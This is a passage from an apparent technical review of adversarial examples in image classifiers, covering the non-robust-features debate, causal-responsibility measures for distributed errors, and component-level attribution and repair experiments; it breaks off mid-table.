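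Robust networks can be more linear than fragile ones because a response can be straight without being steep. If a score changes at a constant rate of 0.01, a small attack hardly moves it. Bartlett and colleagues mention an earlier training method that keeps a network nearly linear around each image while making it resistant to one-step attacks. Goodfellow's phrase "too linear" combines straightness with steepness, and it is the steepness that makes the network vulnerable.

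Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide the best evidence for the role of steepness. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, including PGD training and direct penalties on the gradient, and attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost exactly, whatever the training method. Penalising the gradient at the clean image also gave about the same balance of accuracy and robustness as training against multi-step attacks. At that budget, most of the vulnerability comes from the slope at the clean image. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, so curvature can have a larger effect.

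Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to test linearity by training small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay. The networks' confidence under FGSM differed clearly, but their accuracy curves crossed repeatedly. Weight decay mainly limits the size of the weights, so this experiment also tests the networks' steepness more than their linearity.

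A direct test of straightness would compare the actual change in the score with the change that the first gradient predicts. Let s be the score of the wrong class minus that of the correct one, and η the full perturbation. At each fraction t of the way along the path, calculate

R(t) = [s(x + tη) − s(x)] / [t · η·∇s(x)]

If R stays near 1 up to the full budget, the response is nearly linear along the attack, however many bends it has. If R falls well below 1, the bends remove much of FGSM's predicted effect. If R rises well above 1, the bends add to that effect, and the slope at the clean image accounts for only part of the error. In the two-pixel example, the gradient changes by 250%, from (1, 1) to (3.5, −1.5), but R stays at 1 along the FGSM path.

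Measuring R on ordinary and robust networks, using the same budgets and both FGSM and PGD perturbations, would distinguish between the two views. Melamed and colleagues plotted nearly the same comparison, but only for robust networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied ordinary networks, but reported how much the gradient changed, not how far the score departed from its prediction. If ordinary networks had R values near 1 and much steeper slopes than robust ones, the linear account's claim that the effects of small changes add up would be almost entirely correct. Values far from 1 would mean that the effect of each small change depends heavily on the others, so no fixed list of per-pixel contributions could describe the attack.

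## Do adversarial perturbations carry real features or only model errors?

A network that responds strongly to a faint pattern may be faulty or may be using evidence sensibly. If the pattern helps to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, the network is doing what its training rewarded, and an attack that reverses the pattern gives it false evidence. But if the pattern means nothing outside one set of weights, the network has a defect that better training might remove without reducing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues used relabelled datasets to show that standard attacks change real evidence at least some of the time. In August 2019, the online journal Distill published comments on their paper with their replies, and much of the later research grew out of that exchange.

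### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that contain no features of the target class. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards that class, so it tends to add whatever predicts it. If the target is "plane", for instance, the attack may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and minimised

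L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ at the right answer, so it penalises any change that would also move them towards another class.

All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. An attack counted as transferring if a newly trained ResNet18, not used to construct the attack, also classified the image as the target class.

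| Attack | Budget | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 8/255, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 2.5, 2-norm | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5, 2-norm | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The new attack fooled the network it targeted almost as often as PGD did, under the same limit on perturbation size. Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment, in which each altered image takes the label of the next class, and tested the resulting networks on ordinary photographs.

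| Perturbations in the training set | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, 2-norm | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, 2-norm | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new networks learned to predict the shifted labels from visible content, and learned nothing that helped them predict the true labels. The perturbations could still have carried real features, because visible content predicts the shifted labels so well that a network could overlook a weaker signal. Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment with random targets, which make visible content almost useless for predicting the labels. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% with ordinary PGD perturbations.

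In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. They said the result strengthens the link between transfer and real features, since new networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their earlier plot of transfer against learning for different architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

They also restated their claim that networks would remain vulnerable even after engineers had fixed every bug. That claim requires only that some adversarial examples use real features. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. A dataset might contain a useful but fragile pattern that only certain architectures can learn. Nakkiran agrees that standard PGD finds real features, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of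 their papers suggest.

### Vulnerability from overfitting alone

Nakkiran's other example was a dataset of black or white squares, each the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Each pixel is −1 for black or 1 for white, plus random noise of up to 0.1, and a tenth of the images have the wrong label. Average brightness still identifies the colour even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9. Nakkiran argues that these data contain no non-robust features under any reasonable definition.

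After a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data.

The wrong labels explain the difference. A white square labelled "black" differs from the other white squares only in its pixel noise, so a network can fit its label only by responding sharply to tiny differences in that noise. An attacker can then exploit that sensitivity. The effect needs both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. It closely resembles what happened with Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, where a linear classifier became fragile by fitting images that no rule could classify.

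In this case, it makes sense to blame the training procedure, and stopping training earlier fixes the problem. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example as a demonstration of something theory had already predicted. They also used it to support their own point about data, because standard networks trained on the squares stay robust when there is no label noise or overfitting.

### Is the definition too loose?

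Nakkiran also objected that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because every dataset has features that meet it. For any robust feature, someone can define a fragile one that has the same value on every image in the dataset.

With the squares, for example, let f be 1 for a white image and −1 for a black one. Let g equal f when every pixel is within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and −f otherwise. The two features agree on every square that can occur, so they are equally useful. But some pixel is almost always close to the edge of the permitted range, and an attacker can reverse g by pushing that pixel slightly past the edge. So g is a useful, non-robust feature, although it contains no information about the data that f doesn't.

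The objection is right about the formal definition, which places no limit on which functions count as features. One remedy is to consider only features that a particular network has learned, as Mouton and colleagues do in their study of medical images. But then whether a dataset has non-robust features depends partly on the network, so the definition can't separate the data's contribution from the model's.

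Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a related problem without using such artificial functions. For a feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a 2-norm budget of ε,

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (length of the weights) / (standard deviation of the feature)

Suppose input a has a standard deviation of 1 and a usefulness of 0.90, while input b is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 0.01. An attack of size ε = 0.02 lowers the usefulness of a only to 0.88, so a alone is robust. The combined feature a + 50b has a standard deviation of about 1.12 and a usefulness of 0.80. Its weight vector has a length of about 50, so the same attack lowers its usefulness by 0.89, to −0.09. The combined feature therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though b causes nearly all of its fragility and adds nothing to its usefulness, which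 comes entirely from a.

A useful, non-robust feature can also be a sum of many weak signals, as in the task with 10,000 weak inputs. Goh split photographs of trucks and frogs into separate directions of variation and built useful, non-robust features from them. Directions that represented fine detail were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust.

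Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows contaminated features, but replied that such features can't explain the results of their permuted-label experiment. An attack on the contaminated feature a + 50b mainly changes b and leaves a almost as it was, so in the permuted dataset a would still indicate the original class. A new network would learn to associate a with the wrong label and then fail on ordinary photographs, but the actual network got 43.7% of them right. Goh had made the same observation. Both sides consider finding a more precise definition an open problem.

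### How much of the result leaked in

In the other comment, Goh measured how much of the random-target result came from faint traces of robust features that the attack had added. Because the ten features in this test are linear, Goh could calculate that each stays useful for at least one class under any perturbation with a 2-norm of up to 0.25. The classifier's predictions also stay the same within that distance for at least 80% of test images.

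Robust features alone gave 23.5% accuracy with random targets on CIFAR-10, where the total accuracy was 63.3%. They can therefore account for at least 37% of the total, or at least a quarter of the accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which gives a share of only 27%, but 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet.

Goh found no such leakage with permuted targets. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the permuted dataset partly to guard against it, so their main claim doesn't depend on the random-target result. They still regard that result as evidence that PGD alters features in the data and that networks can learn from labels that look wrong to people.

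In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the new networks were learning by distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new networks could not be copying weights, because the effect also appears between different architectures. They added that copying features would support the original hypothesis, because a network that copied only useless features would do badly on ordinary photographs.

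### When different networks make different mistakes

Nakkiran's perturbations didn't transfer, and new networks learned nothing useful from them. Failure to transfer alone would be much weaker evidence of a defect, because two networks may use different real features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the example of two models that each use a separate part of the input. An attack on one part doesn't affect the model that uses the other, even if both parts contain genuine evidence. The paper also describes an altered dataset on which two models were vulnerable to different small perturbations, and fooling both models required combining the perturbations.

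Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this idea on deep networks in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They made perturbations that pushed a ResNet-18 towards one random class and a VGG-16 towards another, so that one network might classify an image as a dog and the other as a frog. This worked for over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the ResNet's or the VGG's target classes as labels.

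Trained on the ResNet's targets, a new ResNet-18 classified 51.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly and a new VGG-16 classified 53.9% correctly. Trained on the VGG's targets, a new VGG-16 scored 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 scored only 10.2%, no better than guessing. When the two attacked networks were both ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, all four scores were between 50.1% and 59.2%. A single perturbation can therefore contain usable evidence for two classes, which different networks weigh differently. Some of this accuracy may have come from leaked robust features, since the targets were random. Waseda and colleagues also leave open whether some mistakes have another cause.

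A single perturbation may also combine evidence shared across networks with quirks of the attacked network. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using 270 networks. For each photograph, they gave every network ten slightly noisy copies and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Averaging should mostly cancel the parts specific to one network and leave the parts that networks share.

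The averaged perturbations had visible shapes, such as the outline of a shark. For one attack, people shown only the perturbation chose the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. At a max-norm size of 0.02, a perturbation from one network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while an averaged perturbation lowered it to 13.2%. For three attack methods, keeping only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline left accuracy at 32.2–37.0%, while keeping only the background part left it at 60.6–69.0%.

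The attacks in these tests had no target class and mostly weakened the visible features of the original object. Averaging also emphasises whatever networks have in common. The results therefore show that shared evidence is present, but not how much of a normal, single-network attack depends on it.

A theorem suggests why real evidence and accidents would occur together. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. For two classes, with labels yₖ of +1 and −1, the best perturbation towards the positive class is proportional to

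λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₙyₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images and the λs are positive weights. The perturbation adds a little of every positive image and subtracts a little of every negative one. It looks like noise, but it contains whatever the images in each class have in common. It also contains accidents of the particular training set, so the theorem doesn't exclude the kind of overfitting seen with the squares.

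Kumano and colleagues also proved that a network can learn to classify real images from perturbations added to random noise. Using noise removes another source of leakage, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph whose target label happens to be "horse".

### Small parts of visible patterns

A fragile pattern can be real evidence and also part of what people see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many fragile patterns are small parts of larger, recognisable ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than dataset artefacts unrelated to the animal.

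To distinguish these possibilities, they trained networks on relabelled images, where only fragile features should help predict the labels, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

| Dataset | Guessing | Trained with random targets | Trained with permuted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
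| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9 | about 11% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover four robustified test sets, made with networks trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. With permuted targets, which control for leakage, the CIFAR-10 result is only slightly above chance. The evidence is clearer on ImageNet-9, a set of small images in nine animal classes. However, Crawford and colleagues later found that robustified images can still contain fragile features, so some of the success may have come from those features rather than from patterns that fragile and robust features share.

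Springer and colleagues also predicted that different networks would share robust features more widely than fragile ones, so attacks made on a slightly robust network would transfer better. The attacks did transfer better, especially those with a target class. Targeted attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly failed to transfer, but those made on a network trained to resist 2-norm perturbations of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. If fragile features are often parts of robust ones, an engineer can't simply delete the fragile features from the data and keep the rest.

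### Features that only some training methods use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test of what counts as real. They argued that a useful feature should help under many ways of learning, as ordinary image content does. For example, a meaningless mark stamped on every cat picture would predict "cat" but teach a network nothing about cats.

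They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using networks trained with labels, then trained new networks on these datasets in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images.

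The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although training with labels on the non-robust images gave 0.645. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they shared an architecture.

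The comparison somewhat favors the robust images. Li and colleagues made the non-robust images by changing random photographs by at most 0.5 in the 2-norm, so an image labelled "frog" might still show a truck. A method that learns without labels will probably represent the truck rather than the faint perturbation. The robust images were made without this limit and can look like the class on their labels.

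Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They made images from random noise, so there was no truck to learn, using fragile features from a network trained to match altered copies of the same image. New networks trained by the same method reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but those trained with labels reached only 18.7%, and those trained to fill in hidden patches reached 10.1%. Fragile features therefore seem to depend on how a network is trained.

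Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This limits how much the features reveal about the objects in an image, but it doesn't make them errors, because a classifier's task is to predict labels and these features predict the labels of new photographs. They can still mislead a classifier without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

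### What share of attacks uses each weakness

Crawford and colleagues come closest to measuring how often ordinary attacks exploit features rather than bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They then compared the four networks' average class probabilities for the clean image and for its adversarial version. To set the scale, they divided this difference by the typical difference between a clean image with the original label and one with the target label.

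The table covers successful 100-step PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image had changed class, which suggests the attack altered data features. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the attack probably exploited a bug in one network.

| Max-norm budget | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
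|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, between about a quarter and two thirds of successful attacks look like bugs, depending on the threshold. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, almost none do. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, but PGD mainly changes features once the budget is large enough. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the share below 0.10 fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

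In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10. Far fewer attacks succeeded against that network, and its accuracy was still 61.6%. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell to 3.5% only at 32/255, where the attacker could also reverse most of the features the network relied on.

An attack can pass the loosest threshold with a score of 0.2, which is still far from a full change of class, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. The figures therefore don't mean that 99.8% of ordinary attacks at 8/255 work purely through real features. In Nakkiran's test at the same budget, only 52.1% of PGD attacks made a new network choose the target class. This is compatible with the 99.8% figure, because an attack can shift another network's probabilities without making it give the same wrong answer.

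The method also treats anything the networks share as a data feature. It would count a flaw common to all ResNet-50s as a feature, and a real pattern that only one of the five networks had learned as a bug. The effects of superposition, which Gorton and Lewis consider a cause of adversarial examples, could count as either a feature or a bug, depending on whether separately trained networks arrange their internal features alike.

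In a separate check that supports the distinction, Crawford and colleagues took adversarial images made at 16/255 and applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. Bugs thus occupy small regions where the network's prediction changes sharply, much like the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues first suggested.

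This sharpness suggested a possible repair, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average max-norm change needed to alter data features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. At 8/255, the network got 0.6% of images right, about the same as an ordinary one, because the attacker could still reverse the features the network had learned.

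## What can be blamed when an error is the sum of many small parts?

Whether an attack reverses a real pattern or exploits a quirk of one network, the wrong answer may be the total of thousands of small effects. It is tempting to conclude that nothing in particular is to blame, but that could mean any of three things:

- No single input change matters much, so undoing one leaves the answer wrong.
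- No single component carries the effect, so restoring one neuron, channel or layer leaves the answer wrong.
- No component is faulty, so an engineer can't remove the weakness by repairing one part without losing much ordinary accuracy.

In a linear classifier, tiny pixel changes all act through one component, the output unit that adds up the weighted pixels. Restoring that unit to its clean value undoes the whole attack, so its patch effect is 1. But the unit adds its inputs correctly, so it isn't faulty, and every linear classifier, robust or fragile, needs one.

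A network can also have a fault that is not in any single part. In the earlier example of a neuron that receives four copies of one pixel, the uneven weights make it seven times as sensitive to an attack as equal weights would. None of the four weights is wrong by itself, because each would be harmless if combined with different weights.

The competing accounts support different claims:

| Account | Each input change matters little | No single component carries the effect | No component is faulty |
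|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes, if the gradient is spread over many inputs | Leaves this open | Yes, since even random networks are fragile |
| Non-robust features | Yes, if many weak patterns add up | Leaves this open | Yes, since the patterns do predict the label |
| Interference | Yes, for internal features as well as pixels | Partly, since many small overlaps can add up in one feature's reading | Mostly, since overlap lets a network represent more features |
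| Particular components | Leaves this open | No | No, if a repair holds up against new attacks |

### Three verdicts on one pixel

In the worked example of the linear account, 150,528 equal pixel changes raise the score from −1 to about 0.054, just past the threshold of 0. Undoing one change lowers the score by 0.000007 and alters nothing else. The answer stays wrong until someone undoes 7,671 of the changes, no matter which, and the score falls just below 0.

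Under the "but for" test used in law, something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. Each pixel change fails this test, although undoing all of them would prevent the error. If the attacker had changed only 142,858 pixels, which is just enough to cause the error, undoing any one change would restore the right answer, so every change would count as a cause. The changes are the same size in both attacks, and the test gives different results only because the larger attack changes more pixels than necessary.

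The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each change an equal share. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the components of a network. They require that the shares add up to the whole result, that a part which never makes a difference gets nothing, and that interchangeable parts get the same. They also require that when a result is the sum of two measures, each part's share is the sum of its shares of the two. Only one formula meets all these conditions:

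share of part i = average over all orders of [V(parts before i, and i) − V(parts before i)]

Here V is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. If we make the pixel changes one at a time in random order, the answer flips at the 142,858th change. Each change has a 1 in 150,528 chance of being in that position, so its share is 1/150,528.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a rule that lies between these two. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before that factor became decisive. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree is 1. For the pixels, 7,670 other changes would have to be undone before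 any one became decisive, so each change has a degree of 1/7,671.

This calculation treats each change as either present or absent. If pixels could take any value from black to white, altering one other pixel could lower the score by as much as undoing about 143 changes, and the degree of responsibility could be as high as 1/54. Chockler and Halpern let the modeler exclude unreasonable settings, and here it is sensible to allow each pixel only its original value or its attacked one.

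The table compares the rules for three versions of the attack.

| Attack | But-for test | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142,858 pixels, ε = 0.007 | 1 | 1/142,858 | 1 |
| All 150,528 pixels, ε = 0.007 | 0 | 1/150,528 | 1/7,671 |
| All 150,528 pixels, ε = 0.014 | 0 | 1/150,528 | 1/79,100 |

Shapley shares divide up one error, so they always total 1. Degrees of responsibility measure how close each change is to being decisive, so they need not total 1, and in the second row they total about 19.6. Doubling the budget doubles the effect of every change but cuts its degree of responsibility to about a tenth, because the attack now has a much larger margin. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to measure fault tolerance, since a system can survive the loss of any part with a low degree of responsibility, and an attack can likewise survive the loss of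 any such change.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the definition of cause behind this rule with a legal test called NESS. Under NESS, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each pixel change passes this test because it belongs to many sets of 142,858 changes that are just large enough to cause the error.

The rules assign blame differently only because the classifier turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Undoing any one change removes exactly 1/150,528 of the shift in the score, which is also that change's Shapley share. Experiments on components should therefore measure scores as well as yes-or-no answers.

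### Testing components one at a time

Restoring or ablating one component is also a but-for test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that such tests miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 1 to a third neuron, whose output can't exceed 1. Setting either signal alone to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 removes the effect. Each neuron's Shapley share and degree of responsibility are both 1/2.

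Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous duplication in large language models. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, and each measurably changes a continuous score. But a threshold like the one in the GoogLeNet circuit search can still hide a sum of many small effects.

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by switching off active components and switching on inactive ones. For a long sum, neither test reveals anything if the experimenter looks only at the final answer, because undoing one pixel change leaves the answer wrong and making one change to the clean image leaves it right. The experimenter has to alter parts in groups, and there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

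Tracing a chain of effects through a network can also mislead. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the ducking and the ducking causes the survival, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an attack may change an early filter that strongly affects a later neuron, and that neuron may affect the answer, even though the filter makes no difference to the answer. We can safely infer that the filter matters if all its effects have to pass through that neuron, as every pixel's effect passes through the output unit of a linear classifier. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks among individual neurons or attention heads.

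### Fitting a sum to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, deal with the number of groups by sampling them at random. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), analyses one image at a time. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they set a random 5% of its 22,720 convolutional filters to zero and recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They repeated this 100,000 times and used linear regression to find the coefficients that best fit

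margin ≈ b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is 1 if filter i is on and 0 if it is off. The coefficient wᵢ is the filter's estimated contribution to the margin on that image.

For new random ablations of the same size, the correlation between the predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65, compared with 0.34 when the prediction came from adding up the effects of ablating each filter separately. The two figures were about 0.75 and 0.52 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.76 and 0.65 for a vision transformer. These networks therefore behave partly additively at the level of components. But the first correlation, 0.65, means that the predicted margin accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the actual margin. The rest comes from interactions between filters, which no list of separate contributions can capture, and from errors in estimating the coefficients.

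The coefficients also depend on the share of components ablated. For the two neurons that duplicate each other, ablating a random half of all components would give each neuron a coefficient of about 0.5. Ablating 5% would give each only about 0.05, because the other neuron would nearly always remain to compensate. COAR can therefore still underestimate components that have backups.

Shah and colleagues then used the coefficients to choose which filters or other components to remove, without retraining the networks. They compared each component's contributions on the images whose predictions they wanted to change with its contributions on other images.

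| Aim | Components removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one photograph labelled "keyboard" | 3 | The label became "ballpoint pen", which was right |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20% |
| Help the group of bird photographs with the lowest accuracy | 210 | Accuracy on the group rose from 64% to 83% |
| Remove a planted trigger, a blue square that means "airplane" | 25 | Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 37% to 84% |
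| Resist misleading words added to photographs | 300 | Accuracy on digitally altered photographs rose from 51% to 89% |

The trigger and the misleading words are attacks, but they are easier to localise than most adversarial perturbations. The trigger is the same blue square in every image, and a network can have a few filters that respond to it. Ordinary perturbations differ from image to image, and so did the most important channel in GoogLeNet.

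Shah and colleagues suggest using component attribution to study adversarial perturbations but did not do so. One could estimate the coefficients for a clean photograph and its adversarial version, subtract one set from the other, and count how many components account for most of the difference. A few dozen large differences would point to a bottleneck, while thousands of small ones would support the additive view. The differences would mean little unless the regression also predicted ablations on the attacked image well.

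Researchers have tried simpler comparisons on language models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) scores each layer by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the loss, then measures how much the score differs between ordinary and adversarial text. A large difference shows that the layer's influence changed, but not whether the change caused the error. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks attention heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tests the ranking by ablating or restoring the top components in turn. On one task the method did worse partly because it explained the score for one answer and missed components that lowered the scores of competing answers. It could miss components behind an adversarial error in the same way, since an attack can succeed by lowering the right answer's score as well as by raising a wrong answer's score.

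A successful edit is also weak evidence that the removed components were faulty. Removing three filters corrected the ballpoint pen error, but it also lowered the margin on some photographs of crosswords by more than 5 points. The filters evidently helped the network recognise crosswords, even though they contributed to its error on one photograph.

### Attacking the repaired network

Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find the filters that an attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, relied on most. They ran PGD at 16/255 towards random wrong labels and scored each filter by its contribution to the difference between the attack's success rate and the network's clean accuracy. Replacing the outputs of the top 16 filters with their averages cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

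This is only limited evidence that 16 filters were to blame, because the perturbations had been made for the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still attack the edited network successfully. The edit did reduce the success rate of attacks made on networks of other designs, by 37% on average. The 0.1% figure also includes only images that received the attacker's chosen label, so the network may still have mislabeled some of the others.

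In the linear classifier, a repair can defeat the original attack and still achieve little. Suppose an engineer removes 7,671 pixels from the sum and the clean score stays at −1. The old perturbation now raises the score to just below 0, so the classifier gives the right answer. But the smallest per-pixel change that causes an error has risen only from about 0.0066 to 0.0070, so an attacker can succeed again by changing each remaining pixel by 0.0071.

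In a deep network, the attacker may not need a larger perturbation, because a new search can find one that acts through different components. In the robot experiments, the attack moved to another pathway when the researchers restricted the first one. Anyone who claims to have removed a fault should attack the altered network from scratch, with full knowledge of the repair, and report how much larger the perturbation has to be. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components provides a baseline.

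The new attack also has to be strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which includes attacks that don't rely on gradients, and used it to retest published defences. Without being tuned to each defence, AutoAttack almost always found lower robustness than the original papers had reported. Among the defences without random elements, there was one exception, where the two figures differed by only 0.03 percentage points. AutoAttack is a minimum standard, since an attack designed for a particular repair may do better.

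### Weights, overlaps and people

In the linear example, removing one weight does not noticeably change the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, but the weights together determine it. The whole set of weights is faulty if another set would classify ordinary images equally well but take a much larger perturbation to fool. Training could then have avoided the fault, as with the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin studied. In the artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs, no set of weights achieves both high clean accuracy and high robustness, so the fragility comes from the task and from the decision to prioritize clean accuracy.

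Overlaps between internal features are also hard to assign to individual parts, because each overlap belongs to a pair of directions. The earlier example with 401 features has 80,200 pairs. An engineer can't correct them one by one, because with 401 directions in 200 dimensions, the squares of the overlaps must add up to at least a fixed minimum. Once the directions are spread as evenly as possible, reducing one overlap increases others. A Shapley calculation would still give each feature a share of the error, but the shares would not show that the problem is how the directions are arranged.

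The training objective is a better candidate for blame in one respect, because adversarial training changes it and makes the model more robust, even to new attacks. But people choose the objective, and whether they are to blame in the everyday sense also depends on what they knew.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the agent thought possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In this sense, a filter or a pixel can have responsibility but never blame, because it has no beliefs. An engineer who trained a classifier in 2012 had little reason to expect adversarial examples, but someone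 who uses ordinary training for a security system today doesn't have that excuse. Chockler and Halpern note that courts may consider what a person should have known as well as what they did know.

### Does the robustified dataset clear the training method?

Engstrom and colleagues argue that no single ingredient of standard training can fully explain adversarial examples. The ingredients they consider include the ResNet design, batch normalisation (a way of rescaling a layer's outputs during training), stochastic gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) and very large numbers of parameters. Networks with all these ingredients became fairly robust when trained on the robustified version of CIFAR-10. This result is a counterexample to any claim that one of these ingredients makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset.

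The logic is sound, but it rules out only that strong kind of claim. An ingredient could still cause vulnerability when combined with ordinary photographs, just as a spark that fails to light wet wood can still light dry wood. The same reasoning prevents us from blaming the dataset alone, since adversarial training on the original photographs also produces robust networks.

The argument also depends on whether networks trained on robustified images are truly robust. To test this, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, made their own robustified CIFAR-10 images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They trained four kinds of network on these images and attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

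| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 51.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
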